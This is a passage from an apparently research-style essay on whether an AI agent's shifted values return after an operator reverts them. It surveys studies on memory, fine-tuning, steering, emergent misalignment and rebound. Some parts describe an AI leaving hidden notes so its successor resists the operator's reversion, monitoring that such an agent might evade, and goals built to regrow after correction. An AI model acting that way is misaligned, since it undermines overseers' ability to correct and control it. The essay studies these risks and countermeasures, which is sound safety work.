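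Patients also usually consent, and they take the drug to relieve their own suffering. The care-home operator changes the agent because of staff hours and late medicines, and the agent might well object if asked. People disagree about whether an AI's consent matters. Even if it doesn't, Liao and Sandberg's case for free choice wouldn't cover the operator, because it excludes choices that harm others, and the operator's choice could harm the residents.

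Finally, an agent's memory may include a written evaluation of what happened. If the care-home agent stored the verdict "moving her visit was wrong", it can read that sentence as easily after the reversion as before. An agent with only the raw record of the fall is closer to Hurley's patient.

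## Do retained memories bring the changed behaviour back?

If the operator restores the old line in AGENTS.md but keeps the agent's memories, those memories could bring the changed behaviour back in at least three ways.

The agent may reason its way from the logged cases to the new ranking again, because it still cares about residents' safety.

The agent may also follow a stored verdict as if it were an instruction. A line in MEMORY.md such as "residents' wishes come first" can change the agent's behaviour even if it doesn't weigh any cases.

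The reverted model may also return to the changed behaviour by continuing a pattern in its logs. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues, so if its logs contain a series of requests it granted, it is more likely to grant the next one. This may be why, in *Inherited Goal Drift*, models that resisted direct pressure still drifted when they continued from the record of a run with a different goal.

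These explanations make different predictions about what happens if the operator deletes the verdicts and keeps only the raw records.

| How the behaviour returns | Injury version | Flattery version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons from the records | Returns once the agent reads the cases | Stays away, unless the agent mistakes praise for evidence |
| The agent follows stored verdicts | Stays away until the agent writes new verdicts | Stays away until the agent writes new verdicts |
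| The agent continues a pattern | Returns if the records show it granting requests | Returns if the records show it granting requests |

The 40 cases in the injury version can help test whether the agent reasons from its memories or imitates them. The agent overrode a wish in every case, so it should keep overriding wishes if it imitates the cases and start granting them if it reasons from them. The operator could give a copy of the agent only those 40 entries, leaving out everything it logged after the shift. If that copy grants more requests than a copy with no logs, imitation can't be the reason.

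The explanations also differ in when the changed behaviour would appear. An agent that loads its verdicts in every session may show residual drift, where part of the changed behaviour remains right after the reversion. An agent that has to reason from old logs may behave as the operator wants for weeks, then return to the changed behaviour after something makes it open them. An operator who checked only the first day's schedules would miss this renewed drift.

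### Restoring a description and keeping the memories

Tallam's small experiment, mentioned earlier, tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original description contained instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while an edited version contained instructions to give short, decisive answers with few caveats.

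To build up memories under the edited description, Tallam repeatedly sent the agent five messages from a user who wanted speed. In one, the user said the team hated long analysis. In another, the user asked the agent to remember that momentum mattered more than completeness. The agent's software then selected which exchanges to store.

Tallam compared four conditions: the original description with no memories (the control), the edited description with no memories, the edited description with memories, and the original description restored with those memories kept. In each condition the agent advised on five work problems with incomplete information, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment or release a barely tested software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. In the table, "edited trait" is how strongly an answer showed the decisive style, and "fit" is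 how well it matched the description used in that condition.

| Condition | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Openness about uncertainty | Edited trait | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that survived the restoration is

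(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the decisive style remained, and the agent no longer matched its own description. Thoroughness recovered even less, rising from 3.8 to 4.0, compared with 7.0 for the control.

The memories in this experiment were requests, though, and none of the five messages contained evidence that quick answers had worked out better. In one, the user told the agent to open with what to do and not with caveats. An agent that complies is following an instruction, even if the instruction contradicts its restored description. So we can't tell from this experiment whether an agent would reason its way back to a value it had lost.

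It's also unclear how much the edit itself mattered. A model with frozen weights keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the software puts in its prompt. An agent with the same memories would therefore have had the same input as the restored agent, even if its description had never been edited. The edit could have had a lasting effect only by changing what the software stored. To check that, Tallam would have needed to send the five messages to an agent with the original description.

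The 68% figure is also very rough, because it comes from five tasks and one model. Tallam presents it as preliminary evidence that an operator can restore the visible description without restoring the behaviour, and it supports that claim.

### A second pilot with neutral memories

Tallam then ran a larger pilot that didn't depend on a model's scores. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten questions about security operations, three times in each of the four conditions, which gave 240 responses. The memories were now 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks.

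The pilot measured how far each answer was from the control answer to the same question. It did this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the distance is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The effect of restoring the description can be measured by dividing the distance in the restored condition by the distance in the condition with both the edit and the memories. A ratio of 0 would mean that the answers had returned to those of the control, and a ratio of 1 that they had come no closer. The average ratios were 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two days before the run, Tallam had set a threshold of 0.30 for the lower end of the confidence interval, and both models' intervals were well above it.

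The distances themselves make this much less impressive.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited, with memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Restored, memories kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The edit alone moved the answers about as far from the control as the memories did under the restored description. Perhaps almost any change to a prompt moves answers by roughly this much, and if so, the ratio would be high whatever the memories contained. The pilot compared each control answer with itself, so it did not measure how much two answers from the unedited agent differ.

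Two answers can also be equally far from the control but quite different from each other, so the restored agent's answers may not have resembled the edited agent's at all. Because the memories were written in advance, they contained no record of anything the agent had done under the edited description.

The memories may have had one visible effect, which was to shorten the answers. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the restoration. Tallam suggests that the model was matching the style of the brief questions and answers in the memories. If so, it would presumably have done the same if nobody had ever edited its description.

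No condition restored the description and also cleared the memories. Tallam has planned a study of 2,700 responses from three models that adds one, but points out that the model would get the same input as in the control condition, so its answers should be nearly the same. Another planned condition replaces the memories with inert text of the same length. That should be more informative, because if the inert text changes the answers as much as the memories do, what the memories contain hardly matters. No results from the larger study appear to have come out by early December 2026.

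*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a more direct way to find out what a memory does. The method replays an agent from the same state and random seed, with and without a change to one memory. It repeats each pair of replays and takes a majority vote on whether the outcome differs. The care-home operator could replay one morning with and without the line "residents' wishes come first". Testing the 40 cases one at a time would work less well, because the other 39 would remain and each case might seem to have no effect even if together they caused the whole shift. The operator would have to remove them as a group.

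### A persona that did come back

In another experiment, restoring the description of an agent's persona worked every time. The experiment followed an incident in which an always-on agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and spoke of him as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced this to the agent's software, which put the description of Paul in the model's instructions at the start of a session but left it out on later turns, while keeping the conversation history.

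When Fraile Navarro reproduced that fault, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions. With the description present on every turn, it failed in none of 20. Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten sessions tested. It also worked in five further sessions where the agent had already spoken of Paul as a third party. The agent returned to speaking as Paul each time, even though its lapse was still in the history.

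So a restored description can work even when the agent keeps its history. But this history gave the agent no reason to stop being Paul, and no user had asked it to. It also contained only a short lapse, so the agent had little of a pattern to continue. A name and manner may be easier to restore than a ranking that the agent has reasons to change.

Fraile Navarro also found that an agent can seem restored when it isn't. Some agents returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them, even though they hadn't got the description back. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had the description. An operator who checks only a few ordinary schedules could be misled in the same way, and should also ask the agent how it would settle conflicts between a wish and the round.

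Shortening the history may not help much. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions, in which many models drifted from their usual manner as assistants. Replacing the earlier parts of a session with a summary did not reliably undo the drift.

### Records that act like instructions

Deleting every sentence that reads like a command may not be enough either. Dabas and colleagues found that stored preferences spilled over into unrelated tasks, even though the memories described episodes from a user's private life and contained no instructions about the task. In one case, an agent with a memory of a user who habitually skimmed novels chose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

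Dabas and colleagues examined the internal activity of one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, to see why. The memories shifted that activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be impatient, frugal and so on. When the researchers shifted it in the opposite direction, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 cases.

This matters most for the flattery version. The restored agent can keep the family's messages without being irrational, since its values can still fit that evidence. But those values might not be stable, because months of praise and accusations could still change what the agent does, much as the novels did.

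The operator could tell the agent to disregard the messages. Dabas and colleagues tried something similar by telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. The share of critical tool settings that got worse fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories.

They also tried a separate filter that passed on only relevant memories. It removed every biased memory in their own scenarios, where none of those memories applied to the task. On a harder set of 50 cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. Such a filter might remove the family's messages. It would not help with the 40 cases, because a fall after a moved visit is clearly relevant to whether the agent should move the next visit.

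These rates come from a worst-case test, in which Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Part of the effect came from words that a memory and a tool setting happened to share. After they swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. The test shows that irrelevant memories can change an agent's conduct, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

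### Verdicts that grow back

If the operator deletes the verdicts anyway but keeps the raw records, some agents will write new verdicts. OpenClaw's background process, which distils daily notes into long-term memory, could run overnight, read about the falls, and again record that moving visits is wrong. The agent would then see the verdict in each session where it loads that memory, and wouldn't need to reason from the cases again.

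The agent might reach a different conclusion from the one the operator deleted. In their puzzle test, Zhang and colleagues found that lessons written in one pass can be better than lessons rewritten step by step. The gap was 17 to 38 percentage points in another of their comparisons, and they suggest that early lessons anchor later ones. The care-home agent may have first revised its view after each injury. After the reversion, it could read all 40 cases together and reach a narrower, better conclusion, perhaps that frail residents should keep their morning visits.

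That conclusion might not stay good for long. On a simulated shopping task, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.64 with lessons drawn from 8 examples, but only 0.20 with lessons drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. Stronger models that managed their own memory also improved at first, then got worse. GPT-5.5's accuracy on puzzles rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% by the 400th step.

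Rewriting can also make a memory more certain than its source. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a person's plan to set up an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Models given a distorted memory had failure rates 84 to 93 percentage points higher on questions that depended on it. In the care home, rewriting could remove the "may" from "she may have fallen because I moved her visit".

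An agent's memory can even record a verdict as approved when nobody approved it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents stored after making proposals that the user never acknowledged. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the stored proposals as confirmed. One of them, OpenJarvis, also kept the limits on a proposal's scope in only 4% to 11% of cases.

Suppose the care-home agent once suggested to a manager that frail residents' wishes should come first, and the manager never replied. After the reversion, the agent might find a note in its memory that the home has agreed to put every resident's wishes first. An obedient agent would have a reason to abandon the restored ranking, because it would believe it had permission.

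Corrections also don't always replace what they correct. In the same work, the other agent, Hermes, kept outdated values after 27% to 47% of revisions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports errors even when the model was given the right records. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and model judges attributed 16 of those errors to a failure to track changes. That is only about 5% of the questions, and human judges tended to count fewer such errors. But a scheduling agent makes many decisions a day, so even a small error rate would bring the old verdict back fairly often.

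*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes to limit such errors by regularly checking summaries against a log the agent can't alter. If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, *T* rewrites can add up to *Tε*. If the system corrects the summary from the log every *N* rewrites, the error stays near *Nε* however long the agent runs, provided the correction is accurate. The proposal is theoretical, and its usefulness to the operator depends on why the values shifted. In the flattery version, checking against the log would help remove exaggerations. In the injury version, the accurate log contains 40 harmful cases, so a faithful summary would give the agent back the considerations that the operator wants it to act against.

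### Values that return from other agents

The restored agent may also share a memory store with other agents. If an agent in another home has copied "residents' wishes come first" into that store, restoring one agent's files leaves the entry in place, and the restored agent can pick it up again.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more worrying version. "Memetic spread" here means that an initially rare disposition becomes more common or stronger through long-term memory. In the essay's example, an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does something minor about this, but sometimes it leaves a prominent note urging later instances to care more. As the notes accumulate, the concern may become strong enough to motivate the AI to act against the developer.

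If a care-home agent wanted to protect residents and expected the operator to restore the old ranking, it would have a similar reason to leave a note for its successor, perhaps somewhere the operator was unlikely to look. Deliberate notes would be harder to deal with than accidental ones because the agent would be trying to get round the operator's precautions.

Redwood Research suggests precautions including separate memory stores, periodic resets, and a monitoring copy of the AI that cannot read the shared memory. The developer could also ask the AI to report signs of spread, but an AI that reads a note and comes to agree with it might not report it. A monitor without the memories avoids that problem, though it may lack the context to recognise a bad decision. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example.

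### Goals designed to return

An operator who wants to restore an agent's earlier values would consider it a failure if the agent lost them again. In *Goals That Grow Back*, however, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants agents whose goals return after someone removes them. He thinks that if someone deleted the sentence stating an AI's goal, the goal would not return in most present systems, because it exists only in the prompt. A person's honesty, by contrast, also depends on habits, relationships and memories of the harm lies have caused, and these could rebuild it.

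Goertzel says that an agent "possesses" a goal if its ordinary thinking and memory processes restore the goal, and the goal's control over behaviour, after damage. He uses a measure of how far the agent is from holding the goal securely. The agent's normal operation must tend to bring this measure back towards zero, and damage must raise it only in proportion to the damage's severity. Over many rounds of change, the goal survives if repair lowers the measure by more than the next round raises it.

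One of Goertzel's repair rules closely matches the injury version. If the statement of a value is missing but the memories behind it survive, the agent derives the value from them again. He plans to build this rule into agents based on his OmegaClaw software. He thinks OpenClaw agents have goals to a much smaller degree, because memory guides their thinking less.

Goertzel proposes copying an agent into an isolated environment and damaging the copy in measured ways. The tester might delete the stated goal, erase some of the supporting memories or cut the goal's links to action, and then time the recovery. This would give each goal a number, its "regenerative depth", which should predict how well the goal survives other kinds of damage. The care-home operator could use the same test to find out how many cases it must erase before the new ranking stops coming back. Goertzel writes that experiments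 "will be done soon" and reports no results.

The main difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, seems to be that the dial measures only how far an agent has moved from a goal, not whether it had good reason to move. An agent with a firmly held bad value could therefore treat a correction as damage and undo it. Such an agent would undo the operator's reversion as readily in the flattery version as in the injury version. The mechanism could also work in the operator's favour if the original ranking had deep support, because the agent would then have treated the shift itself as damage and resisted it.

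### An experiment with good reasons in the memory

None of these experiments reversed a change in an agent whose memories contained good reasons for that change. Tallam's agents had memories of a user's requests and later neutral trivia, Fraile Navarro's had memories of ordinary conversation, and Dabas and colleagues' had anecdotes that didn't apply to the task. The injury version, in which philosophers would most expect the value to return, is therefore untested.

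Such an experiment would not be difficult to run on agents with frozen weights. A researcher could give every copy of an agent the same restored description and vary only its memories:

- 40 reports in which the agent overrode a wish and an injury followed, with no verdicts
- the same 40 reports with harmless outcomes
- the verdict that wishes come first, with no reports
- records of the agent granting requests, with no outcomes
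- unrelated text of the same length

If the agent granted many more requests with the injury reports than with the harmless ones, the content of the evidence would be making the difference. Imitation couldn't explain the gap, since the agent overrides the wish in both sets. A high rate with the verdict alone would suggest that the agent was following an instruction, and a high rate with the records of granted requests would suggest that it was continuing a pattern. The researcher should also repeat the measurements after the agent has had some weeks to summarise its notes, because the changed behaviour may take time to return if its return depends on reasoning.

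Running the test on weaker and stronger models could help show why agents return to a value. If they mostly follow stray verdicts or copy old habits, better models might learn to resist this, which would make selective reversion easier. If they reason from the evidence, better models should return to the value sooner in the injury version, because they are more likely to see what the 40 cases imply.

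## Does a reversal made in a model's weights last?

Sometimes an operator has to change the model itself. The agent's new ranking may be stored in its weights, or the operator may want the agent to put the schedule first regardless of what its logs contain.

A model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again, so a corrected model doesn't drift back over time. The behaviour it was corrected for can still return if the correction worked only on the kinds of prompt the operator tested, or if later training undoes it.

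### Fine-tuning on good examples

To reverse a value shift by fine-tuning, the operator collects requests and writes the answers that the agent would have given at release. One example might be a request for a later breakfast, followed by a polite refusal that mentions the round. A training program goes through the whole set a few examples at a time. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of the written answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable.

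This procedure could also change things other than the agent's ranking. The operator wants the agent to keep its general knowledge, its fluency, and its ability to recall and understand the logs. Researchers usually check knowledge and fluency by running standard tests before and after training. Those tests wouldn't show whether the agent can still use its logs, so the operator would also have to ask it who fell, when, and which visit it had moved.

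### Subtracting or adding a direction

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many character traits seem to correspond to directions in that space. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find such a direction, or "persona vector". Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the model's internal activity *h* over each group, and take the difference:

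*v* = mean of *h* with the trait − mean of *h* without it

While the model runs, software can then replace the activity at a chosen layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

A negative *c* subtracts the trait and a positive *c* adds it. In the flattery version, the operator could subtract a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In either version, the operator could instead add a direction for punctuality, if the model has one. This kind of steering doesn't change the weights, so the operator can switch it off.

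Steering a model too strongly makes it incoherent, so researchers compare their control over the trait with the damage to the model's other abilities. *Steering at the Source* (2026) measures that damage by testing how well the model does on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), predicts ordinary text, and follows instructions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that two 8-billion-parameter models kept their MMLU accuracy under personality steering.

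A model can keep a good MMLU score while its responses to harmful requests change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that prevents a trait instead of reversing it. Software adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, so that training doesn't have to build the trait into the weights, and removes the direction afterwards. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests. But when the method targeted hallucination (stating invented facts), the largest model fulfilled 6% of harmful requests on one test, down from 91%. When it targeted sycophancy, the same model complied with more unsafe requests on one test (59%, up from 42%) and fewer on another.

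The first of these effects may partly be a repair, because the fine-tuning data had weakened the model's refusals. But an operator who subtracted sycophancy from the care-home agent could also change how it responds when a relative asks for an extra dose of medicine. The operator would not see that change in a knowledge test or a week of schedules.

### The best-studied value shift

Researchers have studied reversal most closely in "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

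Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this effect and then tried to reverse it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They tested the model with 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They then fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, a subject unrelated to the original training, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

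Steering also suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues subtracted a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Adding the same direction to the original model made it misaligned. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

The reversal by fine-tuning was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model that had trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that had trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject reverse the bad training more effectively, while examples from other subjects mainly stop it from spreading. If so, the care-home agent might still give way over visits after an operator corrected it with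 examples about meals.

Emergent misalignment may also be unusually easy to reverse. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. Stopping training before it appeared preserved, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task. A late side effect like this could be easier to remove than something the training taught directly. If the care-home agent kept learning in its weights, putting residents' wishes first would be the main thing it learned, so that change could be harder to reverse.

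### Clean answers to ordinary questions

A model can pass the usual tests after a correction and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, both alone and with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code.

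After 10,000 corrective examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It also did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With the coding-style instruction, however, it gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

The corrective training removed nearly all of the misbehaviour. Even with the coding-style instruction, only 0.41% of all answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model appeared aligned on plain questions but gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with the coding-style instruction.

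This matters for selective reversion because the operator keeps the logs. If the agent learned its new ranking in sessions full of reports about falls and moved visits, those reports could act as cues that bring the ranking back. Testing the corrected agent with an empty memory would miss this, so the operator should ask the test questions with the logs loaded, in the same format as when the agent's values shifted.

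### A correction that depended on answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used financial questions that each had a risky answer and a safe one. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The first round of risky answers made the model misaligned. The safe answers corrected it within 40 examples, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky answers. One correction seemed to have made the model resistant to relapse.

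Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid correction and the later resistance largely disappeared, and the second round of risky answers made the model misaligned again. They got similar results with medical advice.

Rao and colleagues' work shows how a reversal can seem more durable than it is, but they tested one small model, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o had the same flaw. A care-home operator could easily make the same mistake, because "I'm afraid the round can't wait" is shorter than an answer that rearranges three visits. The agent might then learn to give short answers without learning much about what to prioritize.

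### Do models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models behave like springs. They say that a model resists training that moves it away from what it learned in pretraining ("resistance"), and that the further such training has moved it, the faster it returns when trained the other way ("rebound").

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier body of data gets worse, roughly in inverse proportion to the size of that body. With |*D*₁| for the amount of pretraining data, |*D*₂| for the amount of later training on values, and Δ for the loss of fit, this gives

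|*D*₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| · Δ₂

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as the value training, the same disturbance would damage the model's fit to the value training about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining. This result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues name that assumption as the theory's main limitation.

Researchers tested for rebound by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

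The evidence for resistance is weaker. Ji and colleagues saved a model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and the reverse. Training later versions on earlier answers always gave a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. But some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. Loss also depends on how predictable the examples are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the model was easier to change.

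None of these models returned to its earlier behavior without further training. Under the theory, a model returns toward what it learned in pretraining, while the care-home operator fears a return to the new ranking. Pretraining taught the agent neither the old ranking nor the new one, so further training might weaken both.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, offers some support for the idea that models return toward their pretrained state. A model fine-tuned on insecure code assigned a harmful reply about the same probability as the pretrained model did, while the version with ordinary post-training assigned it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that the bad examples wore away earlier training rather than creating new tendencies, which would help explain why so few good examples can correct the damage. But Wang and colleagues found just as much emergent misalignment after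 fine-tuning a GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing safety training can't fully explain the misalignment.

### Pulls in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested rebound further and found it in both directions. Safe models quickly became unsafe again when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models returned to normal after a few training steps on good advice.

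Their theory explains this with two forces. Let *s* be the probability that the model gives a good answer. Let *A* be how concentrated its good answers are on a few possibilities, *B* the same for its bad answers, and *D* the pull of the new training examples. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token (a word or part of one), each step of training changes *s* in proportion to

*s*(1 − *s*) · [(1 − *s*) · *B* − *s* · *A* + *D*]

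The terms with *A* and *B* are the rebound. If *A* and *B* are both 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 when *s* is 0.9 and +0.4 when *s* is 0.1, so it pushes *s* down in a well-behaved model and up in a badly behaved one. If the model has only one stock phrase for good answers, *A* is 1, and with *B* still at 0.5 the rebound at *s* = 0.9 is −0.85.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about stock phrases by teaching models to refuse harmful requests in four ways, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. The less varied the refusals were, the sooner the models lost them, even when they were later trained on everyday tasks unrelated to safety. An operator should therefore write corrective examples in many different forms.

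Researchers tested whether a shift still affects a model after training has reversed it. They trained models in one direction, trained them back until their scores matched the starting point, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models changed in the third. After models with emergent misalignment had been corrected, a few training steps on bad examples brought the misbehaviour back.

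The trace was measurable before the third round began. In each of three runs, one small model whose behaviour was back to normal still assigned the original bad advice an average probability per token about 20% higher than before any of this training. Part of that increase may come from training on the good advice, which might also make text on the same subjects more predictable. Huang and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they compared the corrected model with the starting model, not with one trained only on the good advice. But that effect wouldn't easily explain why a longer first round led to faster relearning.

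A care-home agent that keeps learning in its weights would be in a similar position after a reversion. Each time a resident fell after a moved visit, the agent would repeat part of its earlier training, and it might change its ranking again after far fewer than 40 cases.

### Behaviour and what lies beneath it

Fine-tuning can stop a behaviour long before it removes the internal structure behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but could still interpret text that followed them. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

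Halving the size of each training step doubled the time until the models stopped using the rules, but quadrupled the time until they could no longer interpret them. A model that had learned two languages showed a similar separation between use and interpretation after fine-tuning on one of them.

Grammar rules aren't values, but this kind of persistence would be partly welcome in selective reversion. The operator wants the agent to still understand a log entry about a moved visit and a fall, even though the agent no longer acts on it. But whatever lets the agent understand the entry may also make the old response easier to relearn.

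An edit can also stay in place while the behaviour it produced disappears. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering permanently into the weights of five models, then gave the models ordinary further training. They tested two behavioural changes in two training set-ups. In one set-up, the less durable change lost 69% of its effect on average, though only about 0.1% of the training examples opposed it. In the other, it lost 2%. Yet on average, training had undone only 0.4% of the edit. It had apparently restored the earlier behaviour by some means other than reversing the edit.

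An operator therefore can't confirm that a reversal has lasted by checking that the edit is still in the weights. The operator needs to test the agent's behaviour again after every round of training, including rounds meant for something else, such as using a new medicines system.

### Resistance while the model runs

Some models partly recover from steering without any further training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them toward an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of its steered answers. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

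This experiment is weak evidence that a model will defend its values against an operator's edit. McKenzie and colleagues chose topics unrelated to the question, so the model's mistake was obvious from its own text. When they gave an unsteered model the same kind of off-topic opening, it corrected itself even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases. The text itself therefore seems to prompt most of the corrections. Something more may help the model stay on topic afterwards, because its answers after a correction improved more than the presence of on-topic text could explain.

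A changed ranking produces no such obvious error. "Your visit will be at ten, as scheduled" is a sensible, on-topic answer to a resident who has asked for an earlier visit, so the agent would have to compare it with its logs to find anything wrong. Even in the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself less than 4% of the time.

### Training examples and remembered reasons

In all of these reversal experiments, training examples caused the shift. The models kept no record of what had changed them, and examples such as insecure code give no reason to recommend crime. The results therefore show whether traces of a shift remain in the weights and how easily a prompt or further training can reactivate them, but not whether an agent would reason its way back to a value from evidence it still has.

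They apply most directly to an agent whose new ranking is in its weights. In the flattery version, traces may be the main danger, since the agent has little evidence to reason from. In the injury version, the agent could have both the traces and the 40 cases, so removing every trace would still leave the cases.

If the agent's weights never changed, fine-tuning it to put the schedule first moves it away from its release-day weights rather than reversing a change to them. The release-day model already puts wishes first when given the 40 cases, so any pull back toward its earlier training would restore its response to the injuries. Steering has a similar problem, because work by Bigelow and colleagues suggests that enough examples in a prompt can outweigh it.

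Nobody seems to have tested whether a correction in the weights lasts when the agent's memory holds good evidence against it. A researcher could run the experiment proposed in the previous section on corrected copies of an agent. If the copies that read about injuries granted more requests than those that read about harmless outcomes, the operator could expect the new ranking to return as cases accumulated. If both groups kept to the schedule, the reversal would have lasted, but the agent might have lost its ability to learn from injuries or its concern about them.

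## How does this differ from full rollback?

A full rollback removes any traces of the new ranking from the agent's weights and the 40 cases from its logs, either of which could bring that ranking back. The agent then has no evidence against its old ranking, but it has also lost everything else it learned since the saved state, such as which residents have allergies. After memory deletion, by contrast, the agent still puts wishes first but has no record of why.

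The table compares the three interventions in the injury version, supposing that each does what the operator intends.

| | Selective reversion | Full rollback | Memory deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The old ranking conflicts with the logs unless the operator changes something else too | The old ranking fits what the agent knows | The new ranking has lost its grounds, but no case on file counts against it |
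| Knowledge kept | Everything | What the agent knew at the saved state | Everything except the 40 cases |
| Harm repeated | Depends on the edit: from no new cases to an unlimited number | 11 new cases | None while the ranking lasts |
| Renewed drift | Can begin when the agent rereads its logs | Begins again as new cases accumulate | The agent may drift back to the old ranking |
| Continuity | Keeps its memories but not its ranking | Keeps neither | Keeps its ranking but not all its memories |

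Selective reversion compares better with full rollback in the flattery version, where the restored ranking doesn't conflict with the logs. A full rollback would discard months of useful knowledge to remove one family's influence. The agent would also forget how the family gained that influence, so it would be unprepared for their next message.

### What a rollback has to restore

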